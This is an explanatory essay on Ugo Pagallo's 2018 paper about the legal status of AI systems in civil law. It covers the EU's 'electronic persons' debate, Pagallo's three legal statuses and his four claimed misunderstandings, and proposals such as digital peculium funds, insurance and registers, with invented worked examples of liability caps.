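# Ugo Pagallo's "Apples, Oranges, Robots": Four Misunderstandings about the Legal Status of AI

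## The dispute over electronic persons and Pagallo's three legal statuses

In *Apples, oranges, robots* (2018), Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher at the University of Turin, discusses the legal status of AI systems in civil law, which covers contracts, property and compensation between private parties. The journal *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* accepted the paper on 21 August 2018 as one of nine contributions to a theme issue on governing artificial intelligence.

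Pagallo argues that people who debate "electronic persons" confuse two questions. One is whether an AI system should be a legal person, with its own rights and duties. The other is whether an AI system that is less than a legal person could still create rights and obligations through its acts and be held legally accountable for them. He advises lawmakers to drop full personhood for the medium term. He wants them to seriously consider the lesser status in contract law and tort law (the rules on compensation for harm outside any contract), and to test it on a small scale before adopting it widely.

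### The resolution of 2017 and the letter of 2018

The dispute began with the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017. It passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The resolution was a request to the European Commission, the EU body that drafts legislation, and did not itself create law.

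The preamble explains the worry. Under existing law a robot cannot itself be liable. Its victim can recover if the harm traces back to a particular human, such as the maker, owner or user, who could have foreseen and avoided it. Members of the Parliament feared that a robot taking its own decisions would leave the victim with nobody to sue. They had a parallel worry about contracts, because some machines already choose their counterparties, negotiate terms and conclude deals. In paragraph 59 they therefore asked the Commission to study "all possible legal solutions", and named six:

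- (a) compulsory insurance, which producers or owners would take out, as they do for cars;
- (b) a compensation fund that would do more than cover uninsured damage;
- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance;
- (d) a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot, with one-off or periodic contributions;
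- (e) an EU register in which a robot's number would lead anyone dealing with it to its fund, the fund's limits for property damage, and the names of the contributors;
- (f) "in the long run", a specific legal status for robots.

None of the proposals in (a) to (e) requires a robot to be more than a thing. Humans and companies buy the insurance, pay into the fund, enter the robot in the register and benefit from the limited liability in (c). Only (f) needs a new status, under which the most sophisticated robots would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Members added that electronic personality might also apply where robots take autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties, so the status could cover contracts as well as damage. In paragraph 56 they had already said that, for the present, "the responsibility must lie with a human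 and not a robot".

The contested idea was one long-term option out of six, and Pagallo finds it unclear whether Parliament meant full legal personhood, accountability in contracts and business, or both. The drafting history doesn't settle the matter. In the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), the rapporteur Mady Delvaux wrote of electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations". *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) quotes this phrase, but the adopted text lacks it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) interprets the final version as a practical device for compensating victims that was not intended to give robots human-like rights. That is probably the better reading of the words about damage, but it doesn't explain the words about third parties.

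Opposition to electronic persons predated the resolution. In June 2016 Patrick Schwarzkopf of the VDMA, a German engineering association, told reporters that a legal framework with electronic persons could come "in 50 years but not in 10 years", as Fortune (2016) reported. Organised protest came in April 2018, when Nathalie Nevejans, a lecturer in law at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter to the Commission, which was preparing its first strategy on AI. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, she warned possible signatories that the strategy "could include a legal personality for autonomous robots". Gizmodo counted 156 signatories from 14 countries. By 8 June there were 257, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* puts the number at 285.

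The signatories first denied the premise that self-learning machines would make liability impossible to prove, and attributed it to an overestimate of what robots can do. They then rejected three legal models on which a robot's status might be based.

If a robot's legal status were modelled on the natural person, meaning a human being, the robot would hold human rights, including those to dignity, remuneration and citizenship. The signatories held that this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European human rights convention. If the model were the legal entity, such as a company, there would have to be, in the words Gizmodo quotes, "human persons behind the legal person to represent and direct it", and the signatories said a robot has none. The third model was the trust, an English-law arrangement in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit.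 In the full letter, translated in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, the signatories object that trusts are complex and need specialist skills, that a robot would still need a human trustee behind it, and that the question of liability would remain unresolved.

The objection to the company model is in tension with the rest of the letter. Its signatories denied that liability for a robot's damage would be impossible to prove, which suggests that there is usually some human behind the machine. The letter was also narrower than the publicity around it, since it singled out item (f) and did not challenge insurance, funds or registers. One signatory gave a more modest reason for signing in a RENFORCE Blog post after a seminar at Utrecht University. The signatory argued that Parliament should have studied the issue much more thoroughly and drafted item (f) more cautiously,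 because nobody had a good test for when a computer is "taking decisions".

On 25 April 2018 the European Commission published its strategy, which promised guidance on the existing directive on defective products and a report on possible gaps in the liability rules, both by mid-2019. Pagallo points out that the announcement did not mention electronic personhood. An accompanying Commission staff paper, *Liability for emerging digital technologies* (2018), cites the 2017 resolution only as a call for updated civil liability rules. In his conclusion Pagallo goes further, writing that the Commission "suggested" skipping full personhood. Not mentioning personhood is weaker evidence than an explicit suggestion to skip it, although the Commission was plainly putting its effort elsewhere.

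### Three statuses, three kinds of responsibility

Pagallo defines his categories before arguing about robots. By "AI robots" he means software as well as machines with bodies, including automated traders in finance and programs that send bids, accept offers and execute contracts. Parliament's narrower definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support". He then distinguishes three legal statuses that something can have.

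A *legal person* has rights and duties of its own. Humans are natural legal persons, and companies are artificial ones that own property, sign contracts in their own names and pay their own debts.

An *accountable agent* lacks that independent standing, but its acts create rights and obligations in civil law, for someone else or on its own account. Pagallo's example is the slave in ancient Rome. Roman law classed slaves as things rather than persons, but they traded for their masters, sometimes with money the master had set aside for them (the *peculium*). A merchant who sold grain to a slave had made a deal with legal consequences.

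A *source of responsibility* is something whose effects another party is responsible for. If a defective heater burns down a kitchen, the manufacturer pays. Animals are also sources of responsibility because, according to the European Commission's staff paper, their behaviour is unpredictable and the people who supervise them are normally the ones able to prevent the damage.

The word "person" can mislead in this literature because other writers use it differently from Pagallo. The chapter *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* counts an AI as a legal person if it can bear legal duties or exercise legal powers such as contracting. By that standard, much of what Pagallo classes as accountable agency would already be a limited form of personhood.

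Three kinds of responsibility can apply to each status. Under *immunity*, a rule blocks the claim. Under *strict liability*, the injured party must prove the harm and its cause, but not that anyone acted wrongly. Under liability for *fault*, which the staff paper describes as the general rule in most countries, the injured party must normally also prove that someone acted wrongly, on purpose or through carelessness. Pagallo calls this last kind "unjust damages".

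Pagallo's table pairs three legal statuses with three kinds of responsibility, making nine combinations. He fills it only with labels (I for immunity, SL for strict liability, UD for unjust damages), so an invented example may help. In it, a shop's delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist and wants compensation.

| The robot's status | Immunity | Strict liability | Damages for fault |
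|---|---|---|---|
| Legal person | I-1: a rule shields the robot, and the pedestrian bears the loss | SL-1: the robot pays from its own property, on proof of harm and cause | UD-1: the robot pays from its own property, if it acted wrongly |
| Accountable agent | I-2: a rule shields the robot and any fund attached to it | SL-2: a fund or insurance policy attached to the robot pays, on proof of harm and cause | UD-2: the fund or policy pays, if the robot's conduct fell below the required standard |
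| Source of responsibility | I-3: a rule shields the shop and the manufacturer | SL-3: the manufacturer pays if the robot was defective, or the shop if the law makes owners strictly liable | UD-3: the shop or the manufacturer pays, if it was careless |

The open-access manuscript has "SL-12" in the middle cell, a misprint for SL-2.

A failed deal shows the middle status more clearly than an accident does. Suppose a wholesaler's purchasing program orders ten thousand crates of lemons at an absurd price. If the program is only a source of responsibility, the law treats it like a telephone, so the wholesaler placed the order and must pay or get out of the contract. If the program is a legal person, it is the buyer and owes the money. If it is an accountable agent, its order is a legal act that either binds the wholesaler or gives the seller a claim on whatever fund backs the program, but the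 program still owns nothing and has no rights of its own.

The immunity column is the least developed part of the scheme. Pagallo's only example of immunity is the criminal-law principle that there can be no crime without a law that defines it, but he then leaves criminal law out. The main dispute there, he says, concerns military robots as a new source of responsibility for human commanders and political authorities, and hardly anyone in it asks whether the robots are persons.

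He also leaves out the whole bottom row, which covers robots as a source of human responsibility. It raises questions of foreseeability, negligence and defective products that would, he writes, "require a paper of its own". That leaves six cells, for robots as legal persons and as accountable agents. The choice suits a paper about confusions between those two statuses, but it omits the status that most legal systems already give robots and that the Commission was working on in 2018. The remaining cells hold proposals, and the table cannot show whether amending ordinary liability law would achieve the same results. Pagallo does return to the point late in the paper, to argue that treating robots purely as tools has limits.

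### Apples and oranges

The title plays on the English idiom about comparing things that differ in kind. The apples are accountable agents and the oranges are legal persons. Pagallo finds four misunderstandings in the debate, each of which ties one fruit to the other:

1. If an AI system can act as an agent in law, it is a legal person, or has to be one.
2. If the law treats an AI system as an accountable agent, it ought to treat it as a legal person too.
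3. If an AI system can make contracts as companies do, it should become a legal person as companies are, for the sake of efficient business.
4. If an AI system cannot be held to account, it should not be a legal person.

Pagallo's companion article, *Vital, Sophia, and Co* (10 September 2018), lists three misunderstandings rather than four, and treats the comparison with companies as a variant of the argument that accountable agents ought to be persons. *Apples, oranges, robots* lists the comparison separately, though Pagallo calls it a variant of the first argument in one place and of "the previous arguments" in another. The companion article also traces the three statuses to his 2013 book *The Laws of Robots*, and describes robots as legal persons "with their constitutional rights". A company needs much less than that to own property, and the difference matters to his argument that accountability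 doesn't require personhood.

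## Why agency and personhood do not imply each other: the first, second and fourth misunderstandings

Two yes-or-no questions are enough to describe three of the four misunderstandings Pagallo identifies. The first is whether a thing's acts create legal rights and obligations, which would make it an accountable agent. The second is whether it is a legal person. The answers can combine in four ways.

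| | Legal person | Not a legal person |
|---|---|---|
| **Accountable agent** | A sane adult; a company | A Roman slave; on Pagallo's account, the European Union before the Lisbon Treaty |
| **Not an accountable agent** | An infant; a river with legal personality | A heater; a dog |

Someone who infers personhood from agency is claiming that the top right cell, for agents without personhood, is empty, and a single example refutes that. The other two misunderstandings are that the law should grant personhood to the agents in that cell, and that it should remove personhood from the non-agents in the bottom left cell. These claims are harder to refute by example, because the law may have treated the example wrongly.

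### From agency to personhood

Pagallo attributes the inference "if it is an agent, it is a person" to the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who wrote in a 2011 conference paper that a computer agent would need legal personhood to qualify as a legal agent. In the abstract of the published version, in *From Galatea 2.2 to Watson* (2013), Hildebrandt likewise asks what it would take to accept the agency of computing systems "by giving them legal personhood". The attribution therefore has a basis, but Hildebrandt may not have confused agency with personhood. If a legal system lets only persons act as agents, an AI system there does need personhood first, and saying so is not a mistake. An earlier article by Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2010) has a section headed "Personhood and Agency", so Hildebrandt knew that these were two separate ideas.

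Pagallo finds the same confusion in a 2017 article by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. He cites the fact that they oppose legal personhood for "purely synthetic entities" on moral grounds and for fear of abuse. That is poor evidence, since one can oppose personhood for robots without thinking that agency entails it. Their definition of a legal person, taken from the *Yale Law Journal* of 1928, would have been better evidence. It defines a legal person as a subject of rights and duties, and holds that conferring a right or imposing a duty confers legal personality, so an AI system that owes somebody money is already a legal person.

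Pagallo gives two examples against inferring personhood from agency, the Roman slave and the European Union. The slave example holds up fairly well, although the word "person" was ambiguous even in Rome. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor write in *AI as Legal Persons* that the jurist Gaius used *persona* for all human beings, free and enslaved, while a narrower sense, the ability to take on legal roles, excluded slaves. Pagallo's argument requires only the narrower sense. According to Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, a merchant who had dealt with a slave could sue the master for the whole sum if the master had ordered the deal. If the slave had made the deal while managing the *peculium*, the merchant could sue the master only up to the value of that fund. The slave's acts therefore had legal consequences, although the master was the one sued.

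Pagallo brings in the European Union so that his case need not rest on ancient slavery, but the Union is a weaker example than the slave. It came into being in 1993, and the Lisbon Treaty expressly gave it legal personality only in December 2009. But an organisation can have legal personality without a treaty that says so. The International Court of Justice advised in 1949 that the United Nations was an international person, and held that such a body's rights and duties depend on its purposes and functions, including those its founding documents only imply. Many lawyers reasoned in the same way about the Union, which was already concluding international agreements in its own name before 2009. If they were right, the Union belongs in the top left cell and is not a counterexample.

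He also warns against concluding that an AI system cannot be an agent because it lacks what it takes to be a person. This is logically equivalent to inferring personhood from agency, although it seems to run the opposite way, because "if agent, then person" and "if not person, then not agent" are contrapositives. The example of the slave refutes both claims, since the slave is an agent but not a person.

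Pagallo grants that current AI systems are not self-conscious, do not suffer and have no human-like intentions. A system might still have enough autonomy to make a binding offer, but far too little to deserve personhood. He warns the signatories of the 2018 open letter against conflating agency with personhood, which is a little unfair, given how narrow their objection was.

### Whether agents ought to be persons

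Pagallo thinks some writers hold that if the law treats an AI system as an agent, it should also make the system a person, and he names three such writers.

Two of them are Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who wrote *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). Pagallo quotes them as saying that debates over slavery "remind us of uncomfortable parallels with the past", and takes their point to be that personhood for robots would avoid such debates. The publisher's description does present their book as an argument for legal personhood. But Chopra says in *The Law of Artificial Agents* that the book's aim was a theory of legal agency "with or without legal personality". With that aim, he and White could favour personhood, but they could hardly think that agency requires it.

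The third is J. Storrs Hall, whose *Beyond AI* (2007) predicts a robot that "will act like a moral agent in many ways". Hall would call the robot conscious to the extent that it sums up its actions in a single narrative, and free to the extent that it uses that narrative to weigh what to do next. The passage Pagallo quotes is about moral agency and mentions neither contracts nor legal status. A conclusion about law would require the further premise that moral agents deserve legal personhood. The inference from *legal* agency to legal personhood is therefore more Pagallo's reconstruction than a claim these three writers plainly make.

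Pagallo argues that legal systems give human beings full personhood because of their intrinsic worth, their consciousness and their capacity to suffer. When lawyers ask whether a program can conclude a sale, or whether a fund should cover its liabilities, they are asking how to make business run efficiently, and they can settle that without knowing whether the program feels anything. He says that anyone who wants to move from agency to full personhood must first show that AI systems have some of the qualities for which the law usually grants it.

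The example of the Roman slave supports Pagallo, since it shows that an agent need not be a person. Slaves *should* have been persons, but that does not weaken the example, because their claim to personhood came from being human. A slave who never bought or sold anything had as strong a claim as one who ran a shop. Similarly, if someone builds an AI system that can suffer, the argument for making it a person will start from its suffering, whether or not it signs contracts.

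Personhood can also rest on grounds other than dignity. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) distinguishes inherent reasons for personhood, which appeal to moral worth and autonomy, from instrumental ones, such as accountability and administrative efficiency. Companies are persons for instrumental reasons and have no dignity to respect. Pagallo's reply rules out the inherent reasons for now, but someone could still argue that personhood is the most *useful* legal form for an AI agent. The comparison with companies rests on this argument. Chesterman thinks neither kind of reason is strong enough yet to justify personhood for AI.

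### Whether persons must be accountable

Pagallo calls the fourth argument the trickiest. It holds that AI systems should not be legal persons if nobody can hold them accountable for violating other people's rights. This is another argument he attributes to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant.

They weigh the benefits of legal personhood for robots against its drawbacks. In their view, the two basic purposes of a legal system are to further the material interests of the persons it recognises and to enforce weighty moral rights and obligations, with priority for human beings when equally weighty rights conflict. They find little benefit in personhood for robots. The robots of 2017 could not consistently pass any accepted test of moral status, and nobody was obliged to build robots that would. The drawbacks include two kinds of abuse, by people who use robots as shields against liability and by robots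 that violate rights with no means of paying. They conclude that the difficulty of holding electronic persons accountable outweighs the "highly precarious moral interests" that personhood might protect.

Pagallo replies that the law often separates personhood from accountability. Children and people with severe mental illness are legal persons, although the law does not hold them to account as it does most adults. Pagallo also cites New Zealand, which has given legal personality to the Whanganui river and Te Urewera, a former national park, and he lists the Ganges and Yamuna rivers in India and the ecosystem of Ecuador as further examples.

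In *Legal Personhood*, for example, Kurki (2023) calls infants passive legal persons. They can own property, and others can make contracts or bring lawsuits in their name, but they need someone to administer their rights and are not responsible for what they do.

The rivers are more doubtful examples. The High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons in March 2017, but India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July, more than a year before the journal accepted Pagallo's paper. The Whanganui's status is secure because it rests on a statute, but theorists disagree about what the statute did. Kurki's earlier chapter, *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, denies that any body of water is a legal person, whatever a legislature or court may declare, because a river has no ultimate value and so cannot hold claims against others.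 Another view is that the legal person is really an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. On this view, those humans can be held accountable, so the river is not an example of an unaccountable person.

Pagallo is partly right to attribute this view to Bryson and her co-authors. His objection succeeds against the start of their article, where they adopt a stricter test than they use elsewhere. It requires a legal person to be subject to the legal sanctions that ordinarily apply to humans, and they say that electronic persons would have to meet it. Infants are legal persons, yet they would fail this test. The objection does not apply to the rest of the article, where one heading describes legal persons as "not necessarily accountable" and the list of rivers and parks is almost word for word the one Pagallo later gives.

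A New York court made the mistake more plainly in 2014, in a case Kurki describes, when it refused chimpanzees legal rights because they cannot bear legal responsibilities and duties. Kurki notes an unwelcome consequence of the court's premise, which is that infants and young children are not persons either.

These examples don't answer the cost-benefit case. They show that a legal system can have persons who are not accountable for anything, and that this is sometimes right, but they leave open whether it would be right for robots. An infant has weighty interests, does little damage, and has adults to look after it. A river makes no contracts. Trading programs and delivery robots regularly make deals or cause accidents, so a gap in accountability would harm other people much more. Pagallo comes close to conceding this. He says we should ask why legal systems grant personhood and whether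 AI systems meet those reasons. He also agrees that scholars should not waste time on robot personhood while accountable systems are lacking, so his advice is much the same as his opponents'.

### How much of the confusion is a difference of definition

The most serious objection to Pagallo is that his opponents may be using the word "person" differently. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant call legal personality divisible, meaning that a legal system can treat something as a person for some rights and duties but not for others. They also suggest that personhood may be a matter of degree. On this view, an AI agent with duties of its own is partly a person, and calling it one involves no confusion.

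Pagallo could answer that he denies only *full* personhood, but he is inconsistent. He writes that lawmakers could register AI systems or endow them with capital "without resorting to any kind of AI personhood", then says in the next sentence only that these measures would not make the systems full legal persons. Bryson and her co-authors could accept the second claim, but their definition contradicts the first wherever an AI system has a right or duty of its own.

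Whether this matters depends on the kind of agent. If the lemon order binds only the wholesaler, the purchasing program that placed it owes and owns nothing, so it is not a person even under the 1928 definition. The program is like the slave whose master the merchant sues. Pagallo's point holds in this case, unless the power to make contracts counts as personhood by itself, as it does in Kurki's earlier chapter.

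If the program itself owes the price, it has a duty, and the seller needs something to collect from. Kurki observes that an AI system could pay compensation itself only if it could also own property and be party to transactions, which brings it much closer to a company. Kurki therefore assesses an AI system's power to act in law separately from its responsibility for the results, since a system might have extensive power and no responsibility, or the reverse. Pagallo's middle status covers both versions of the program, but the objection is strong only against the version that owes the money itself.

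Kurki sets out two kinds of answer to whether a program that owes money is a person. On the most common formal view, one right or one duty may be enough. On Kurki's own "bundle theory", personhood is a cluster of many elements, including protection of life and liberty, ownership of property, standing in court, the power to make contracts, and liability. No single element is essential, but typical persons have most of them.

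A Virginia statute gives delivery robots on the pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Read literally, this makes them persons on the formal view. But on the bundle theory they lack nearly everything that matters for personhood. For example, if a driver crushes one, any compensation presumably goes to its owner. Kurki also doubts the literal reading, since the same statute gives rights to bicycles, and suspects that the legislature merely wanted to avoid repeating the traffic rules.

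Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021), in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, offer terms that suit Pagallo better. They use "legal subjectivity" for the possibility of having a right or duty, and "personality", in its usual sense, for a general ability to acquire economic rights and obligations, such as those from contracts and torts. A program that could owe money under only one type of contract would be a legal subject but not a person in that sense. This is roughly Pagallo's middle status. With these terms, it withstands the objection, but only because the definition of a person is stricter.

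German law has a comparable category, *Teilrechtsfähigkeit* (partial legal capacity), which gives an entity legal capacity only under specific rules. Courts have applied it to the unborn and to companies still being formed. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, examines a proposal to extend it to AI. The proposal is attractive because lawmakers would add capacities one at a time, as the system's function required. If they began with full personhood, they would have to justify taking away workers' rights and constitutional rights. Mocanu describes the category as halfway between person and object, but concludes that it "could actually amount to personhood, albeit as a smaller bundle". Its history is also a reason for caution, because it dates from the 1930s, when it helped to disenfranchise Jews by granting them only part of the personhood they were owed.

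So whether agency implies *some* personhood is partly a matter of vocabulary. Pagallo is right to reject the inference from agency to the full set of rights that humans or companies have, but Bryson, Diamantis and Grant don't make that inference.

### Can a middle status last?

Scholars have recently disagreed about whether the law should recognise a status between thing and person. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025), Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard argue that there are only three options. The law can keep an AI system as an object. It can create a fictional person associated with the system, as it does with companies, and abolish that person when policy changes. Or it can recognise the system as a non-fictional person with a "legal identity", as it does human beings, whose basic rights the state cannot withdraw at will. They hold that nothing can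 be upgraded from fictional to non-fictional personhood, and that hybrid statuses are likely to fail. Their main example is slavery, under which the law treated enslaved people as persons in some respects and objects in others, with contradictions that ended in war. They would leave current systems as objects, and tentatively favour legal identity for some future systems that closely resemble humans.

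The example of slavery is a weaker objection to Pagallo than it seems. The law of slavery contradicted itself because slaves were human beings with claims that it did not honour. A purchasing program has no interests, and so has no such claims. Attaching a fund to it might still cause technical confusion, and Alexander, Simon and Pinard would probably class the arrangement as a fictional person, but that is again a dispute about labels. Pagallo could also cite their passing definition of agency as "being a legal person" as further evidence of the first misunderstanding he describes.

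Mukherjee and Chang, by contrast, give the machine's behaviour a legal role without changing its legal status. In their main example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system sends out other AI systems that copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the AI systems, and the user's request was too general to show intent. Under the proposed doctrine of "operational agency", a court would examine three features of the system: how it pursues goals, as a proxy for intent; how it predicts outcomes, as a proxy for foresight; and its safety design, as a proxy for the care that someone took. The court would then trace the chain of causes and divide the blame among developers, deployers and users, but not the AI system itself.

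In Pagallo's terms, the AI system is then still a source of responsibility, in the bottom right cell with the heater and the dog. If courts can trace fault this way, accidents and infringements give less reason to create a middle status. But none of Mukherjee and Chang's five case studies is a contract dispute, and finding out who was careless would not establish whether the lemon seller had made a sale.

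## Companies, funds and registers: the third misunderstanding

Legal systems treat companies as persons because it helps business. If a company goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose no more than they invested, and nobody has to show that the company is conscious or can suffer. The third argument that Pagallo rejects is that if AI systems can make contracts as companies do, efficiency is a reason to make them legal persons too.

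*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) lists what personhood does for organisations: it collects liability in one place, steadies economic relations, lets capital build up over years, and gives others a predictable party to deal with. Pagallo cites Curtis Karnow and Emily Weitzenboeck as supporters of registering AI systems the way companies are. He also cites a 2017 article in which Shawn Bayern and five co-authors argue that an AI system could "inhabit" a company under existing law and so gain some of the effects of legal personality.

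Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, describes how Bayern would do this with an American limited liability company, whose owners are called members. A human sets up the company, adds an AI system as a member, and resigns. The company still exists and can own property and make contracts, but it has no human members. Chesterman thinks this requires a "somewhat tortured interpretation" of the law. LoPucki takes the possibility seriously enough to want reforms against it.

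Bayern's article is an odd example of the mistake Pagallo has in mind, because in Bayern's scheme the legal person is the company, and the AI system only runs it. Thomas Grant, one of Bayern's co-authors, also co-wrote the article with Bryson and Diamantis that opposes personhood for robots. The two articles are consistent, since a lawyer can point out a loophole without approving of it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) comes closer to the argument Pagallo describes. It proposes "A-corps", which are limited-liability entities for AI agents. Limited liability would give people a reason to use A-corps, and so to make their agents identifiable. If too many losses went unpaid, courts could hold owners liable more often, and lawmakers could remove the limit altogether.

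The argument from efficiency is incomplete, though, because a wholesaler who wants to limit the risk from a purchasing program can already put the program in a subsidiary company. Making the program a legal person adds little unless the aim is to have no human owner. Chesterman likewise denies that AI needs a new kind of personhood to take part in commerce.

### The liability shield and the empty account

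Opponents of AI personhood think the comparison with companies counts against it. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, accepts that corporate rights are the best analogy for robot rights, but objects that corporate rights have mainly weakened workers, consumers and voters. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant make a more specific case, based on two abuses they expect.

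One risk is that people would use robots as liability shields. A firm with a risky job would give it to a robot that is a legal person, and the victim of an accident could then sue only the robot. When companies are misused in this way, courts can sometimes "pierce the veil", which means disregarding the company and holding the people behind it liable, but they rarely do. Bryson and her co-authors quote two American scholars, Easterbrook and Fischel, who wrote that piercing, like lightning, is "rare, severe, and unprincipled".

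Courts may have no rule for looking behind a new kind of legal person. This happened with the International Tin Council, an organisation that a group of states used to hold up the world price of tin. When the price collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors tried to recover the money from the member states, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against them in October 1989. The creditors had made their contracts with the Council, and the judges found no rule in English or international law that made its members pay. An arbitral tribunal had looked behind a legal person in 1926, in a case about the Cayuga tribe, but the treaty governing that case expressly allowed the tribunal to apply principles of fairness.

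The other abuse could happen without any human scheming. An advanced robot might have nobody directing it after its creation, whereas a company always has people behind it whom a court might reach. If the robot injured someone, the victim would need a way to sue it, somebody would have to represent it, and it would need money to pay compensation. Lawmakers could make its creators put money in an account at the start, but if that money ran out, the victim would recover nothing. A bankrupt human can still apologise or go to prison, but Bryson and her co-authors think such sanctions would be unavailable or useless against a robot.

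The Tin Council is good evidence that a legal system can create a legal person without settling who pays when it fails. It is weaker evidence against a statute that settles this in advance, and Bryson and her co-authors accept that "very careful planning" might make robots accountable.

### Pagallo's replies

Pagallo first replies that nobody has to choose between treating AI systems like companies and doing nothing, because registers, insurance and a modern *peculium* could make these systems answerable without making them persons. He also replies that companies have different rights in different countries. American companies have privacy and free-speech rights that most European companies lack, and he adds that countries in the continental European tradition cannot hold companies criminally responsible.

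That last claim is too broad. It is true of Germany, and Waltermann (2021) notes in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* that the authorities there use administrative penalties instead. But the Netherlands has had general criminal liability for companies since 1976, France since 1994 and Spain since 2010. Even without the error, the reply shows only that "like a company" doesn't refer to one fixed set of rights, which people who think personhood is divisible already accept. The feared abuses depend on limited liability, which companies have almost everywhere.

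Pagallo then suggests that the law could hold a technology company accountable while treating its AI system as a "data processor" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. He takes the idea from a former head of Italy's data protection authority. The GDPR defines a processor as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that handles personal data for someone else. An AI system that is not a person could qualify only as an "other body", which is a strained reading. The GDPR also requires a contract or other legal act that binds the processor, and can make the processor pay compensation. An AI system with those duties would look much like the legal person Pagallo wants to do without. The usual, simpler reading is that the company that runs the system is the processor and the system is its equipment. Later in the paper, Pagallo calls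 such systems "data controllers", but a controller has the different role of deciding why and how to use the data.

His third reply is that the whole matter is empirical, so most of the weight here falls on the other devices.

### Who pays, and up to what limit

The Roman *peculium* is the model for Pagallo's own proposal. Heine and Quintavalla (2023) explain in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* that in early Roman law a merchant who made a contract with a slave could not sue the master over it. Deibel (2021) writes in *Back to (for) the Future* that the slave's promise was valid but unenforceable in court. Merchants were therefore reluctant to deal with slaves, and Roman magistrates gradually introduced remedies against the master.

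The remedy tied to the *peculium* let merchants recover no more than the value of the fund, after the master had deducted what the slave owed him. If the fund held 10,000 sesterces and the slave owed the master 4,000, the merchants could recover at most 6,000 between them and bore any remaining loss. Another remedy removed the master's priority if he had known about the trading, and a further one let merchants recover whatever he had gained from a deal.

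Heine and Quintavalla stress that the *peculium* was only part of the system. Three of the six remedies they describe put no cap on what the master owed. A master who appointed a slave to run a shop or a ship was liable in full for business within the terms of the appointment. This is awkward for Pagallo, because a wholesaler who installs a program to buy its stock resembles the master who appoints a shop manager, and by Roman standards would owe the whole price of the lemons.

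The *peculium* also dealt with contracts, not injuries. If a slave wronged someone, the master had to pay the damages or hand over the slave. A capped fund for accident victims is therefore Pagallo's extension of the Roman idea.

Karnow, a lawyer who later became a judge, proposed an insurance scheme for AI agents, the "Turing Registry", in 1996. A developer would submit an agent to the registry, which would assess its risk and charge a premium that rose with the agent's autonomy. The registry would then certify the agent, and other parties could refuse to deal with agents that had no certificate. If a certified agent was involved in a loss, the registry would pay the victim without first working out who was at fault. The premiums would limit how much the registry could pay, and a victim with a larger loss would have to rely on ordinary liability law, which Karnow expected to work badly for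 such agents.

Compulsory insurance is the most familiar device. A car's owner pays the premiums, and an injured person claims from the insurer. EU rules adopted in 2021 set the minimum cover for injuries at 6.45 million euros per accident or 1.3 million per victim. This insurance guarantees that some money is available, but it doesn't cap what the person at fault owes, so the victim can still pursue that person for any damage above the cover.

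Pagallo would give a shared driverless car service a "digital peculium", a fund built into the system that would pay for accidents. He presents it as the counterpart of public funds for road victims, and cites an Italian decree of 2005. Insurers finance the Italian fund through a levy on motor premiums. It compensates victims in cases such as those involving untraced or uninsured drivers, up to the minimum cover the law requires, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

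The Italian fund fills the gaps that insurance leaves and does not limit anyone's liability, whereas a *peculium* belongs to a single agent and limits what its master owes. Pagallo conflates the two, and does not say who would pay into the digital version, what its limit would be, or who would bear losses above that limit. Izumo (2018), in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, tests the idea on an autonomous taxi and concludes that a robot could have such a fund without being a person. This supports Pagallo on the legal form, but the economic questions remain open.

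### A fund of one million euros

The answers affect how much victims can recover. In an invented example, a delivery company owns 100 robots and pays 1 million euros into a fund for the whole fleet. By law, victims can claim from the fund but not from the company. One robot causes a loss of 300,000 euros, which the fund pays in full. Nobody tops up the fund before another robot causes a loss of 1.5 million euros. The fund pays its remaining 700,000 euros, and the victims bear the other 800,000.

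Now suppose the company had instead made each robot in the fleet a separate agent from the start, with its own fund of 10,000 euros. It would have set aside the same total, but the same two accidents would turn out very differently.

| | One fund of €1 million | 100 funds of €10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid on the loss of €300,000 | €300,000 | €10,000 |
| Paid on the loss of €1.5 million | €700,000 | €10,000 |
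| Borne by the victims | €800,000 | €1,780,000 |
| Left in the funds | nothing | €980,000 |

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats AI personhood in economic terms, as a separate pool of assets with limited liability. Creating another AI entity costs almost nothing, so an owner can divide a business among as many as it likes, and minimum capital rules for each entity become much less effective. Requiring owners to group a few units together hardly helps. With five robots to a fund, each fund in the example would hold 50,000 euros, and the victims would still bear 1.7 million of the 1.8 million lost.

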